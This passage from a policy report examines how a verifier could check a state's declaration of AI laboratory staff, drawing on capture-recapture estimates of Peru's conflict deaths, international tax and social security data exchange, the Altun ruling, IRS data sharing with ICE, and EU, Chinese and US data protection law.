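Shining Path guerrillas fought the Peruvian state from 1980 to 2000, and many witnesses to the killings feared reprisals or lived in remote villages. *How many Peruvians have died?* (Ball, Asher and colleagues, 2003) combined the testimonies collected by the country's truth commission with five other databases and found 24,692 documented deaths. From the overlaps between these sources, it estimated a total of 69,280 deaths (95% interval 61,007 to 77,552). Earlier figures had ranged from 23,000 to 35,000.

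Their estimate also changed who appeared most responsible. The records attributed 11,564 deaths to the state and 9,243 to the Shining Path, but the estimates were 20,458 for the state and 31,331 for the Shining Path. The human rights groups had concentrated on state abuses, so about 95% of the documented Shining Path deaths appeared only in the commission's own database. Only 187 appeared both there and in another source.

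Most regions had too little overlap to estimate the Shining Path's killings directly. Ball and his colleagues therefore estimated the total deaths caused by both sides, estimated the state's share separately, and subtracted it from the total.

In 2019 the economist Silvio Rendon rejected the subtraction. He estimated deaths directly for the nine regions with enough overlap and extrapolated to the rest. This gave about 48,000 deaths, with the state responsible for more of them than the Shining Path. An earlier model of his, in *A Discrete Choice Approach to Estimating Armed Conflicts' Casualties* (2012), had given about 28,000.

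Two of the commission's analysts, Daniel Manrique-Vallier and Patrick Ball, replied that regions with a lot of overlap tend to have few unrecorded deaths, so extrapolating from them gives too low a total. They also had a new list from a government survey, which raised the number of known Shining Path victims to 17,687, higher than one of Rendon's estimates of 15,089.

In a rejoinder, Rendon pointed out that his main estimate was 18,341, which is much closer to 17,687 than the commission's 31,331 is. He also showed that the subtraction method predicted a negative number of deaths for at least one combination of lists in 26 regions.

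Negative death estimates are a serious flaw in the commission's method. But the closeness of Rendon's estimate of 18,341 to 17,687 is weak evidence for his method, because 17,687 counts only recorded victims. If his estimate was right, the lists had already captured about 96% of all victims.

The two-list formula gives a rough check. *Estimating the Number of Fatal Victims of the Peruvian Internal Armed Conflict* (Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont, 2019) reports 9,336 Shining Path victims on the older lists and 12,442 on the new one, with 4,090 on both. From these counts, the formula estimates a total of about 28,400 victims. For it to give 18,341, the overlap would have to be about 6,300, so the researchers would have to have missed more than a third of the true matches. This check is not decisive either, because the estimate would be too high if the new survey had reached different communities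 from the earlier projects.

With the new list, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont no longer needed to subtract. They published a cautious estimate and a higher one that rested on weaker assumptions. *Doubly robust capture-recapture methods for estimating population size* (Das, Kennedy and Jewell, 2021) reanalyzed the commission's original data, using each victim's age, sex and location to allow for differences between the lists.

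| Analysis | Data | Total deaths | Shining Path | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Original lists | 69,280 | 31,331 | 20,458 |
| Rendon | Original lists | About 48,000 | 18,341 | More than Shining Path |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, cautious | New list added | 58,234 | 33,736 | 22,331 |
| Manrique-Vallier and colleagues, higher | New list added | 65,958 | 34,267 | 29,391 |
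| Das and colleagues | Original lists | 68,874 | Fewer than the state | More than Shining Path |

Das and colleagues almost reproduced the commission's total but attributed more deaths to the state than to the Shining Path, and even more to unidentified perpetrators. Smaller choices also affect the estimates. Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont estimated 80,562 deaths in a preliminary analysis that treated the country as a whole. Dividing it into 12 regions gave 64,212, and 26 regions gave 59,900. A verifier would have to make similar choices about how to group laboratories, cities and jobs, and the declaring state would have a reason to contest each one.

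### What an estimate could justify

An estimate of 1,000 staff against 800 declared would justify asking the state about the 100 people whom the verifier can name. The answers would also change the estimate for the other 100, who have no profile. If the state shows that 90 of the named people have left or never did covered work, 410 valid profiles remain and the estimated total falls to 820. The estimated number of missing people with no profile then falls from 100 to 10.

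If the state can't explain the named people, or if many of them work in the same undeclared office, the verifier would have good grounds for an inspection. The agreement could specify in advance the lists, the model and the size of the gap that triggers an inspection. A trigger of 20 people would be too low for a laboratory of 800, because missing 5% of the matches can create a gap of 42. To avoid tailoring their model to the answer, Manrique-Vallier, Ball and Sulmont had two of the team run the calculations while the third drew the regions without seeing the results. A verifier could divide the work the same way.

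As Das and colleagues suggest, the verifier should also report how the estimate changes if the lists are not independent. In the example, half of the declared staff have profiles. If only a quarter of the undeclared staff do, the 100 whom the verifier found imply 400 omissions and a total of 1,200 staff. If three-quarters do, there are about 133 omissions and a total of about 933. The verifier can't tell from the two lists alone which figure is right.

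Because of that uncertainty, an estimate could not prove a breach by itself. Courts and commissions have used capture-recapture. Analysts presented estimates of killings in Kosovo at the trial of the former Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević, and Guatemala's commission relied on the method as one of several grounds for finding that the army had committed genocide. In both cases, however, witnesses and records had already established that killings took place, and the estimates helped to show their scale. A dispute over a declaration of AI staff may be about whether the missing people exist at all, and the state can fairly ask the verifier to identify one.

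A low estimate doesn't show that the state declared all its AI staff, because the state may have used professional-network profiles to choose whom to declare. The verifier should still carry out an inspection if other evidence supports one.

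## How tax and insurance records are already shared between states and agencies

Tax and social insurance offices already send each other records about people who live in one country and work or save in another. These channels may not spare a verifier from negotiating a new one, because most of them carry records about people the verifier doesn't need to check, and treaties limit what the recipient may do with the rest.

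### The existing channels

The oldest way for countries to share tax records is on request. Most tax treaties between two countries include a version of Article 26 of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) Model Tax Convention, which lets one country's tax office ask the other's for records relevant to a tax case. For example, an American citizen who works for a laboratory in Beijing still has to file an American tax return, so the IRS could ask the Chinese tax office what the laboratory paid her. The Convention on Mutual Administrative Assistance in Tax Matters allows similar requests among roughly 150 countries and territories.

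Tax offices in the European Union also send each other some records without being asked. The European Commission's *Evaluation of Council Directive 2011/16/EU on administrative cooperation* (2025) lists employment income among the categories they have exchanged since 2015. If an engineer lives in Belgium and works for a laboratory in the Netherlands, the Dutch office reports her wages to the Belgian one, but it sends nothing about a colleague who both lives and works in the Netherlands. The European Court of Auditors' *Exchanging tax information in the EU* (2021) notes that the OECD has no equivalent standard for automatically exchanging income records.

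The OECD's Common Reporting Standard covers bank accounts, and more than 100 countries had committed to exchanging data under it by the end of 2019. Banks identify customers who live abroad, and the local tax office passes their balances and interest to the country where they live. A balance doesn't show who pays the customer, though one of $900,000 may suggest that she is well paid.

Both automatic systems send records to the country where the person lives. For most covered staff, that is the declaring state, so the foreign records go to that state and not to the verifier.

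Social security agreements are more useful in this respect. They spare people who work abroad for a short time from paying contributions in two countries. If a laboratory posts an engineer to its office in another country, her home insurance office issues a certificate that typically names her, her employer and the dates of the posting, and the host country can ask to see it. Many agreements also let offices exchange contribution histories when someone claims a pension. EU countries and a few neighbours send such information through a shared network, the Electronic Exchange of Social Security Information. However, an office has no reason to send anything about someone who has spent her whole career in its country.

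| Channel | What passes through it | Does it link the United States and China? |
|---|---|---|
| Request under a tax treaty | Records relevant to a tax case | Yes, under a 1984 treaty |
| Multilateral tax convention | Much the same | No |
| EU automatic exchange | Wages and some other income of people who live in another EU country | No |
| Common Reporting Standard | Bank and investment accounts | No, the United States doesn't take part |
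| Social security agreements | Certificates for posted workers, some contribution histories | No |

The multilateral convention doesn't link the two countries because China joined the version amended in 2010, which the United States has signed but not ratified. In 2014 the two governments reached a provisional arrangement under the US law on accounts that Americans hold abroad, but they don't appear to have signed it. The 1984 treaty may not last, since a presidential memorandum of February 2025 ordered a review of whether to suspend or end it.

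### The two rules that limit tax exchange

Under the text that the OECD (2012) approved, a tax office may request only information that is "foreseeably relevant" to applying the treaty or to enforcing its country's own taxes. The multilateral convention uses the same standard, according to a United Nations (2005) paper. The 1984 treaty predates this wording and uses the word "necessary" instead. That may make little difference, because the OECD's commentary, in a copy held by the Hong Kong Legislative Council, says the later change of word was not meant to alter the substance.

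Suppose American officials request the full payroll of a Chinese laboratory to look for the 60 missing engineers. Their request has no tax purpose, and the OECD's commentary rules out "fishing expeditions", meaning speculative requests with no apparent link to an open inquiry. A request about one American citizen on the payroll would probably succeed, but it would reveal little about the other 1,149 employees.

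The second rule is that only people and authorities concerned with taxes may see the information, and they may use it only for tax purposes. According to the OECD's *Update to the Commentary on Article 26*, the receiving state may use information about one person to tax another without asking the sender. But it may not give the information to anyone not concerned with taxes, even if its own freedom of information law would require it to. An American tax official who noticed an undeclared engineer in a Chinese reply could therefore check the engineer's tax return but could not tell the officials who verify the declaration. An international inspectorate could not use the channel, since only tax authorities can make requests.

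A state can relax the second rule by consent. The United Nations (2014) describes a clause that permits other uses if the laws of both states allow them and the supplying state authorises them. The amended multilateral convention has a similar provision. But if the declaring state decides case by case, it can refuse whenever a record would embarrass it. Consent also doesn't affect the first rule, so the tax office still needs a tax reason to request the record.

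An AI agreement would therefore do better to include its own clause on exchanging records. The clause could make records available if they are foreseeably relevant to checking the declaration, and name the body that may receive them. It would also have to cover people who are not on the list, or the verifier could not use it to look for missing staff. It could authorise these uses in advance, so that the state could not withhold consent later.

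National law might need to change too. Section 6103 of the American tax code forbids the IRS to disclose tax records unless an exception applies. The exception for foreign governments covers tax agreements, so Congress would probably have to write a new exception for AI.

Individuals can sometimes get partly around the problem by consenting to the release of their own records. American taxpayers can authorise the IRS to send their records to someone else, as they often do when they apply for a mortgage. The 800 declared staff could sign such forms to help confirm that the entries on the list are correct, but this would not help to show that the list is complete, because nobody would ask the 60 undeclared staff to sign.

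### How well exchange works in Europe

Tax offices in the EU exchange millions of records a year under common rules and have a financial reason to use those records. The European Court of Auditors examined the system from 2014 to 2019 and visited five countries. Its findings suggest how an exchange might perform even when no government is trying to hide anything.

Tax offices' automatic reports of wages and other income arrived on average 12 months after the end of the tax year. If an engineer started work in January 2026, the receiving country would learn of it around the end of 2027. The most useful identifier is a tax number issued by the receiving country, but from 2015 to 2017 the records included one for only 2% of taxpayers. The receiving country had to match most people by name, address and date of birth.

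The five countries matched between 68% and 99% of these records to their own taxpayers. At those rates, a verifier with 800 names would fail to match between 8 and 256 of them. None of the five investigated the records it couldn't match, but a verifier looking for omissions would have to start with those.

The auditors also traced what happened to 75 records of employment and other income that the five countries had received in 2016. The tax offices had matched 51 to a taxpayer, but the auditors found evidence that the offices had used only 13 in a tax review or audit. The auditors chose the sample partly by risk, so these proportions might not hold for all records.

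Replies to specific requests were more useful. Most of the 50 that the auditors examined were relevant and arrived in time to help, probably because a tax inspector had asked for each one and was waiting for it. But across the EU only 59% of replies met the six-month deadline, and six months is ample time for a state to move a team to another employer.

Automatic exchange has improved since. The European Commission's evaluation, which covers 2018 to 2023, found that tax offices could not match 5% to 15% of the data in the main categories, and that they used the data widely but not systematically. The Commission proposed most of these rules, so it has an interest in judging them favourably, but even at its rates, 40 to 120 people in a list of 800 would go unmatched. In June 2026 the Commission proposed a central service for checking tax numbers. It also wants member states to send whatever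 their national authorities hold on six categories of income and capital.

These results favour asking about particular people over demanding a regular data feed, though a verifier would still need a laboratory's full payroll to find anyone missing from the list.

### The Altun case

A state may also be legally required to accept a foreign record. EU social security law imposes this duty for posted workers, and in the 2018 *Altun* case the EU Court of Justice had to decide what happens when the record appears to be fraudulent.

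Belgian inspectors investigated Absa, a construction company that had almost no staff of its own and used Bulgarian subcontractors on its sites. The Bulgarian workers had certificates, then called E101 and now A1, stating that they belonged to Bulgaria's social security system, so Belgium could not charge contributions on their wages. To qualify for the certificates, the subcontractors needed to do significant business in Bulgaria. A Belgian magistrate requested a judicial inquiry in Bulgaria, which found that they did almost none.

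In November 2012 Belgium sent its findings to the Bulgarian office and asked it to review or withdraw the certificates. In April 2013 the office sent back a list of the certificates and stated that the companies had met the conditions when it issued them, but it didn't address the evidence.

Under the court's earlier decisions, a certificate bound the authorities and courts of the other country until the issuing office withdrew it. This protected workers from paying twice, but it left Belgium dependent on an office that would not look at the inquiry's findings.

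The court kept the general rule but added an exception for fraud. Belgium first had to give the Bulgarian office concrete evidence that someone had obtained or used the certificates fraudulently. If the office failed to take that evidence into account within a reasonable time, a Belgian court could examine it. The court could then disregard the certificates if it found that the conditions for them had not been met and that someone had intended to evade those conditions. The accused had to have a chance to answer. An inspector could not disregard a certificate on her own authority. In a later case about the airline Vueling, the court confirmed that the issuing office must first have a chance to review the certificates.

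A verifier could face a similar difficulty. Suppose an old visa file and a photograph place an engineer at an undeclared office, but the declaring state's insurance agency certifies that she works for a furniture company. If the agreement treats that certificate as final, the verifier can do little except ask the agency again.

The agreement could instead adopt a version of the court's exception. The state's certificate would count as evidence at first. If the verifier produced specific evidence against it, the office would have a fixed period, say 30 days, to answer that evidence point by point. If the office only repeated the certificate, the certificate would no longer count as evidence, and the verifier could interview the engineer or visit the site. An evasive answer would not prove a violation, since the Bulgarian office may just have been careless.

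Belgium also had two advantages that a verifier might lack. Bulgaria's judicial authorities allowed an inquiry on Bulgarian territory, and both countries were subject to the same court. The United States and China have no such court, so an AI agreement between them would have to name someone to decide when an answer is inadequate.

### American tax data and immigration enforcement

A government can quickly put tax records to a new use without passing a new law. In April 2025 the US Treasury agreed that the IRS would give addresses to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that deports people who are in the country illegally. The agreement, which has been disputed, relied on an existing exception to section 6103 that lets the IRS disclose some information for criminal investigations unrelated to tax.

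| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| April 7, 2025 | The Treasury and Homeland Security secretaries sign the agreement |
| May 12, 2025 | A federal judge in Washington declines to block it |
| June 27, 2025 | ICE requests the addresses of about 1.28 million people |
| August 7, 2025 | The IRS reports that it has supplied 47,289 records |
| November 21, 2025 | Another judge in Washington blocks further sharing under the procedure |
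| February 2026 | A judge in Massachusetts bars ICE from using the records |
| September 8, 2026 | An appeals court upholds the November order |

The IRS found a match for about 3.7% of the people on ICE's list. Some of the others may never have filed a tax return, but poor matching also lowered the rate, according to *The IRS Provided Addresses for Nearly 47,000 Persons* (2026), a report by TIGTA, the Treasury's inspector general for tax. When ICE supplied no tax number, the IRS program required the name and address to match exactly, so it rejected a record if one agency wrote "AVENUE" and the other "AVE".

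The same program also accepted requests it should have rejected for lacking a proper address, because it treated any five- or nine-digit number as a postcode. For example, it processed entries such as "failed to provide" followed by 00001. The IRS later estimated that under 5% of the records it had supplied, or fewer than 2,400, were for requests with incomplete or insufficient addresses.

TIGTA also found that when the IRS sent the data, ICE had not resolved security problems that the IRS had identified in 2023 and had missed three deadlines for reporting its progress.

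In February 2026 an appeals court refused, in one lawsuit, to block the IRS from sharing taxpayer information with ICE. It held that the law allows the IRS to disclose addresses for criminal investigations in response to a valid request, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court gives OK to IRS to keep sharing information with ICE*. In September a panel of the same court considered, in another lawsuit, how the agencies had made the exchange. It found that the procedure "indisputably contravenes the requirements" of the tax code, according to FedScoop's *Appeals court keeps block on IRS from sharing taxpayer data with ICE*. ICE had named the same contact person for all 1.28 million requests and had not explained specifically why each person's information was relevant, as Mundo Now's *Federal Appeals Court Blocks IRS Data Sharing With ICE* (2026) reports.

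After the September ruling, the procedure remained suspended while the lawsuits continued. The IRS can still answer individual requests that meet the legal conditions, and the Department of Homeland Security, which includes ICE, said it would keep using every legal tool available. The department has also tried to buy taxpayer numbers from private companies, according to press coverage collected in TaxProf Blog's *TIGTA* (2026). The limits in section 6103 bind the IRS and those who receive its records, but they don't necessarily bind a company that obtained the same number from a customer.

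The IRS supplied the data four months after the agreement, and the first court order against further sharing came more than three months after that. This delay is worrying for people on a declaration, because even a court that forbids an agency to use a list can't make officials forget what they have read. An American judge could have done even less if the list had gone to a foreign government.

A state may also fail to keep promises about its own agencies even when it makes them in good faith. Accounting Today's *IRS sharing tax info with over 1,100 organizations* reports an audit that found 1,124 agreements to share tax data, including 30 that the IRS office responsible for tracking them did not know about. A government that received engineers' salaries and home addresses for verification might later want to use them for recruitment, sanctions or visa decisions. An agreement could ban those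 uses and require a log of everyone who opens a record, but the declaring state would have to trust the log.

It would be safer for the verifier to read the records without taking them away. ICE told the IRS that it instructs its staff to view tax information at a federal prosecutor's office or work with an IRS agent, though TIGTA couldn't confirm that they do. Inspectors could likewise read a laboratory's payroll in a room at the tax office and take notes only on people they wanted to ask about. But the declaring state would then know which files they had opened, and could prepare the people in them before the interviews. To prevent this, the inspectors could open the whole payroll and keep their notes private.

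## Data protection and data export laws

If the verifier asks for the names, employers and foreign travel of the 800 declared staff, data protection laws will cover most of these records and restrict who may send them abroad. An agreement drafted with those laws in mind could lift many of the restrictions, but not all of them.

| | What a treaty could settle | What needs more than a treaty | What a treaty can't override |
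|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The grounds for disclosing and exporting the records | Laws letting officials use payroll and travel files for verification | Privacy rights in the EU Charter |
| China | The conditions for export | Approval to release any state secrets | Nothing that a court would enforce against the government |
| United States | Exemption from the rule on bulk data | Probably laws to open tax files and compel laboratories to cooperate | The constitutional limits on searches |

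### A request to a laboratory in Paris

If an American agency asks a laboratory in Paris for staff records, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires the laboratory to have a legal basis for disclosing the data and a separate ground for sending them outside the EU. A foreign authority's request provides neither, according to *Guidelines 02/2024 on Article 48 GDPR* (2025) from the European Data Protection Board, which brings together Europe's privacy regulators. Article 48 prevents European authorities from enforcing a foreign demand for personal data unless the demand is based on an international agreement.

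The GDPR offers six legal bases, and the Board considers how each would apply to a foreign request.

| Legal basis | Could the laboratory use it? |
|---|---|
| Consent | Usually not when an authority is exercising its powers |
| A contract with the person | No |
| A legal obligation | Yes, if an agreement lets the verifier demand records directly |
| A task in the public interest | Yes, if EU or national law provides for the disclosure |
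| Someone's vital interests | Only in cases such as a child's abduction |
| The laboratory's legitimate interests | Only exceptionally, after weighing the employees' rights |

The agreement therefore has to let the verifier approach laboratories directly. If it provides only for cooperation between governments, the laboratory should generally refer the request to the French authorities. The Board knew of few agreements that allow direct requests, and its one example, a protocol on cybercrime, was not yet in force. The Board also warned that an agreement may be too vague to serve as a legal basis.

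Purpose limitation is another obstacle. The laboratory collected its payroll data to pay people, and it generally can't reuse the data for an incompatible purpose unless the person consents or a law allows the reuse in order to protect an interest such as national security. A French or EU law could name verification as a permitted purpose. Its drafters would have to take more care with the full payroll, because 350 of the 1,150 employees do no covered work and their details are useful only for finding omissions from the state's list. The separate EU law on airline bookings would need a similar change to permit verification.

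Exchanges between national security authorities fall outside the GDPR, so a French intelligence agency could pass the names to an American one under French law. The laboratory would still need a legal basis for giving the names to the French agency.

### Sending European data to China or the United States

Once the laboratory has a legal basis, the simplest ground for a transfer is an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that another country protects personal data well enough. The Commission has made no such decision for China, so a company that sends data there usually relies on a standard contract with the recipient and has to show that the data will receive protection "essentially equivalent" to the EU's.

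TikTok stored European users' data in Singapore and the United States, but staff in China could view it remotely. In May 2025 the Irish Data Protection Commission (2025) fined the company €530 million: €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for not telling users enough about them. In its own assessment, TikTok had identified Chinese laws on terrorism, espionage, cybersecurity and intelligence that differ materially from EU standards. The regulator found that TikTok had not shown that its contracts and security measures made up for the difference.

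In June 2026, Ireland's High Court rejected TikTok's argument on appeal that data viewed remotely from China stayed outside the country. Mondaq's *TikTok案之后，中企出海欧洲数据跨境合规如何破局？*, a commentary for Chinese companies, explains that when an employee in China views the data, the computer loads them into memory, which counts as processing in China even if the computer stores nothing. A verifier in Beijing who viewed a French payroll on screen would also be receiving a transfer.

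The case also shows how slowly the law protects people. The regulator ordered TikTok to suspend the transfers if it didn't comply within six months, but the High Court put the order on hold in November 2025 because it considered the risk to users limited and temporary. The Supreme Court left the hold in place, according to RTÉ's *TikTok EU-China data transfers should be allowed during appeal, Supreme Court confirms*. Stanciuc (2026), in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok’s China data-transfer ban*, reports that the June judgment upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law but required the regulator to reconsider the suspension, which left the company free to continue the transfers. More than a year passed without a suspension taking effect. TikTok denies that the Chinese authorities have ever asked for European users' data, but an engineer whose details did reach a foreign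 government during such a delay could not get them back.

During the inquiry TikTok repeatedly assured the regulator that it kept no European data on servers in China, but in April 2025 it admitted that it had found some there. A verifier that promises to keep a staff list on one computer could make a similar mistake, so its promise deserves some doubt.

The EU adopted an adequacy decision for the United States in 2023, but it covers only companies that have certified under the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, so an American verification agency could not use it. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the decision. The court refused in September 2025, according to *General Court Confirms Adequacy of U.S. Data Protection* (Pingen and Wahl, 2025). A notice from Malta's data protection regulator, *European Court dismisses an action for annulment of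 the new framework* (IDPC, 2025), explains that the court confirmed only that American protection was adequate when the decision was adopted.

The adequacy decision relied partly on the independence of the Federal Trade Commission, whose members the president could then remove only for specified reasons. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court held in *Trump v. Slaughter* that he can remove them at will. Mondaq's *Supreme Court Decision Raises New Questions For EU-US Data Transfers* explains why this may make European courts more likely to annul the adequacy decision. The Board asked the European Commission to review it. *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that in November 2026 officials on both sides remained confident, while Latombe's appeal was still pending. Courts had already struck down the two previous EU-US arrangements,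 so an AI agreement would be safer with its own provisions.

Those provisions could supply both the legal basis and the ground for transfer. Under the Board's guidelines, they would need to include enforceable rights for the people concerned, limits on passing the data on, extra protection for sensitive data, and independent supervision and redress. China would have to let someone independent check what its agencies did with the list, and let a French engineer complain if they misused it. Neither China nor the United States seems likely to accept this for an agency that works closely with its intelligence services.

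An international inspectorate might accept it more easily. The same transfer rules apply to international organisations, and in July 2025 the Commission adopted its first adequacy decision for one, the European Patent Organisation. A new inspectorate could design its data protection rules to seek a similar decision. However, its legal immunity might make it harder for an engineer to get redress.

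If no other legal basis for a transfer is available, the GDPR has an exception for transfers that are necessary for important reasons of public interest. EU or national law must recognise the interest, and the Board interprets the exception narrowly, as meant mainly for occasional transfers. It might cover a single urgent inquiry about the 60 missing engineers, but it would be a poor basis for sending 800 names every year.

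A treaty would override the GDPR if the EU concluded it, but not if France alone did. Neither kind of treaty would override the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice stopped a draft agreement on sending airline booking data to Canada, partly because Canada could have kept ordinary passengers' data after they had left the country. A court could object in the same way if an AI agreement let a verifier keep everyone's travel records indefinitely.

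### A request to a laboratory in Hangzhou

In China, the laboratory's main problem is that it needs government permission to answer the verifier. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law forbids anyone to give personal information stored in China to a foreign judicial or law enforcement body without the Chinese authorities' approval. Article 36 of the Data Security Law applies the same rule to all kinds of data, and a company that breaks it can be fined up to 5 million yuan in serious cases.

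Neither law defines "foreign law enforcement body", and an agency that checks compliance with a treaty might not be one, though few laboratories would want to rely on that. If it is not, the ordinary export rules apply, which depend on how much information the laboratory has sent abroad since January 1.

| Information exported | Usual requirement |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100,000 people, nothing sensitive | None of the three formal routes |
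| 100,000 to 1 million people, nothing sensitive | Standard contract or certification |
| Sensitive information on fewer than 10,000 people | Standard contract or certification |
| More than 1 million people, or sensitive information on 10,000 or more | Government security assessment |
| Any "important data" | Government security assessment |

A request for the names and employers of 800 people falls in the first row of the table. Adding their travel data probably moves the request to the third row, because Chinese law treats a person's movements as sensitive. But the official standard contract requires the foreign recipient to accept supervision by the Chinese regulator, and a foreign government would be very unlikely to sign it.

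The government could also classify the list as "important data", a category for data whose leak could endanger national security or the economy. A company doesn't have to treat its data as important data until a regulator has told it to or published a notice. A regulator could easily justify such a notice for a list of the country's leading AI staff.

Recent changes have made the rules clearer but no looser for a verifier, and approval under Article 41 is still required. Regulations in force since January 2025 recognise a legal duty as a reason for exporting personal information, which could help if a Chinese law ordered laboratories to cooperate with the agreement. Detailed rules for the certification route took effect in January 2026, as did amendments to the Cybersecurity Law that raised its fines.

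A treaty could remove most of these obstacles. Article 38 of the Personal Information Protection Law allows exporters to follow the conditions in a treaty that China has joined, and Article 41 requires the authorities to handle foreign requests according to treaties. The treaty could therefore approve exports in advance, so that the laboratory wouldn't need to ask each time. Files held by government bodies, such as tax records, have to stay in China unless they pass a security assessment, and the treaty could set conditions for those too. State secrets would remain a separate problem. If the list behind China's exit controls is a state secret, an official who showed it to an inspector without clearance could go to prison.

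Chinese courts don't strike down treaties or laws for violating the constitution, so an engineer could not stop her government from handing over her file. The government can also refuse to hand it over whenever it likes. A European government that says the law prevents it from supplying a record may be telling the truth, but a Chinese refusal on the same ground is closer to a political decision, and the verifier can treat it as one.

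### A request to a laboratory in San Francisco

The United States has no general federal privacy law to stop a private laboratory from giving a foreign verifier the names of its staff. State laws such as California's give employees some rights over their data but generally don't stop an employer from disclosing records when the law requires it.

Government files have more protection. The Privacy Act of 1974 forbids federal agencies to disclose records about a person without her written consent unless an exception applies. One exception is for a "routine use" compatible with the agency's reason for collecting the record. The border agency could publish a notice declaring verification a routine use of its travel records, though a court might find that verification isn't compatible with border control. The Act covers only citizens and permanent residents, so an Indian engineer on an H-1B visa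 has less protection than an American colleague.

Other laws fill some of the gaps. Tax files are confidential under the provision that blocked the transfers to immigration officers. Visa records are confidential too, and the State Department may share them with foreign governments only for limited purposes, mainly related to crime and visa decisions. These limits could also prevent the United States, when it is the verifier, from passing its old visa files to an international inspectorate.

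The newest obstacle is a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025. It restricts commercial transactions that would give China, Russia and four other countries access to large amounts of Americans' sensitive data. The rule sets thresholds for what counts as a large amount, based on the data involved over the previous 12 months.

| Kind of data | Rule applies above |
|---|---|
| Human genomes | 100 people |
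| Fingerprints and other biometric identifiers | 1,000 people |
| Precise location | 1,000 devices |
| Health or financial data | 10,000 people |
| Linked identifiers, such as Social Security and device numbers | 100,000 people |

A list of 800 names, employers and trips is below every relevant threshold. If a Chinese verifier asked for the fingerprints of all 1,150 employees to settle doubtful matches, the request would exceed a threshold. The rule might still not apply, since the laboratory would not be selling anything. The rule also exempts transactions that federal law or an international agreement requires or authorises, so an AI agreement could avoid it by specifying what the laboratory must supply.

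Tax files are harder to access. A treaty approved by the Senate can override an earlier statute if it takes effect without further legislation, but courts often find that a treaty needs a law to implement it. An agreement the president makes without Congress generally can't override the tax code. Congress would therefore probably have to pass a law in either case.

No treaty can override the Fourth Amendment, which protects people and businesses from unreasonable searches. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that police could not make a hotel show them its guest register without first giving the hotel a chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. A payroll is a similar business record. The 1998 law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention requires the government to obtain a warrant if a company refuses an international inspection, and a law implementing an AI agreement could do the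 same. Waiting for a warrant would give a dishonest laboratory time to prepare, so the law would need a short deadline for obtaining one.

### Why the people on the list need protection

These laws would hinder a verifier even if everyone were honest, but there are good reasons for them. A rival government could use the list to decide which engineers to recruit, hack or pressure through their parents. The engineers did not sign the agreement, and few of them could refuse to appear on the list without losing their jobs.

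Iran's nuclear programme shows how serious the danger can be. In 2007 a UN Security Council resolution named several Iranian scientists in a sanctions list, including Mohsen Fakhrizadeh and Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani. Fakhrizadeh was assassinated in 2020. Abbasi-Davani survived a bomb attack in 2010 and died in Israeli strikes in 2025. The attackers presumably had much better sources than a UN document, so the list may have made no difference. An engineer asked to join a list of AI staff would still have reason to consider these attacks before agreeing.

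A stolen list can endanger even people who aren't on it. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers, whom officials linked to China, had stolen background records on 21.5 million people. The Washington Post reported that the CIA then withdrew officers from the embassy in Beijing, because China could compare the stolen State Department records with the embassy's staff and suspect anyone missing from the records. The verifier hopes to find the 60 engineers by the same kind of comparison.

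The harm a declaration adds depends on what it contains. OpenAI has already published the names of 470 people who worked on GPT-5, so a spy would learn little from a list of their names and employer. Their birth dates, passport numbers and travel details would be much more useful to a spy, but a verifier needs them to match records accurately. It makes sense for the verifier to hold a basic list and see the sensitive details only when it has a reason to.

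### Reading the records on site

The simplest way to limit what leaves the country is to send inspectors to the records. China has accepted this before, for audits of companies listed in New York. The American audit regulator has to inspect the firms that audit these companies, but for years China would not let it see the firms' working papers. A 2020 US law put the companies at risk of removal from American stock exchanges. In August 2022 the two governments reached an agreement, and more than 30 American inspectors spent nine weeks in Hong Kong examining the papers of two audit firms. The inspectors chose which audits to inspect and saw the complete files, but they could view and not keep some details, such as personal information.

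This is encouraging, because the same Chinese data laws were already in force. But China had a strong reason to cooperate, since its companies stood to lose access to American investors. An AI agreement would need to provide a comparable incentive.

Using a reading room doesn't by itself exempt a disclosure from the law. Under the Board's guidelines, Article 48 covers every way a European company might make data accessible to a foreign authority, which would seem to include letting inspectors read a file in Paris. China's Article 41 covers any provision of the information to a foreign body, wherever it takes place. The room does provide a safeguard, because if inspectors can't take copies, it is easier to argue that the agreement limits further use of the data, although they can still remember names.

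The declaring state also prepares the room where inspectors read the payroll. It can remove 60 rows the night before, and the room's security would not stop inspectors from being shown a false document.

### A neutral data room

Both sides could instead bring their records to a computer that neither controls. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, with hardware and software that both states have inspected, for checking AI systems without exposing their secrets. They think it could be ready within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Comparing two staff lists is a much smaller job that one computer with no network connection could do.

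The state would load the declaration and the payroll, and the verifier would load its visa files and old online profiles. An agreed program would match them and print only the cases that need an explanation. Afterwards, both sides would watch the drives being destroyed. Unlike the cryptographic methods below, this method lets a reviewer whom both sides trust look at doubtful pairs of names.

Moving the files to a neutral country is an export under all three legal systems, so the agreement would have to authorise it. The move also concentrates the security risk, because a side that had hidden a transmitter in the computer would get everything the other side had brought.

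### Opening only a sample

The verifier can reduce the harm further by checking fewer people. If it draws 100 of the 800 declared staff at random, it does not open the files of the other 700. Even if only eight of the 800 entries were false, the sample would have about a 66% chance of including at least one of them.

Sampling the rest of the payroll is an efficient way to look for omissions. If the 60 missing engineers were hidden among the 350 other staff, a random draw of 20 would include at least one of them about 98% of the time, and the other 330 people would keep their privacy. The inspector would still have to recognise the engineer, which may take an interview. If the 60 are on a different payroll, neither a sample nor a full reading of this one would find them.

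Neither side should choose the names. The state would choose people it had prepared, and the verifier might choose people its intelligence service wanted to meet.

### Sealed entries

A cryptographic commitment keeps an entry hidden while preventing anyone from changing it unnoticed. The state adds a long random number to one engineer's entry and puts both through a hash function, a public formula that turns any text into a short fingerprint. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a fingerprint of 64 letters and digits. The state gives the verifier the fingerprint and keeps the entry and the random number.

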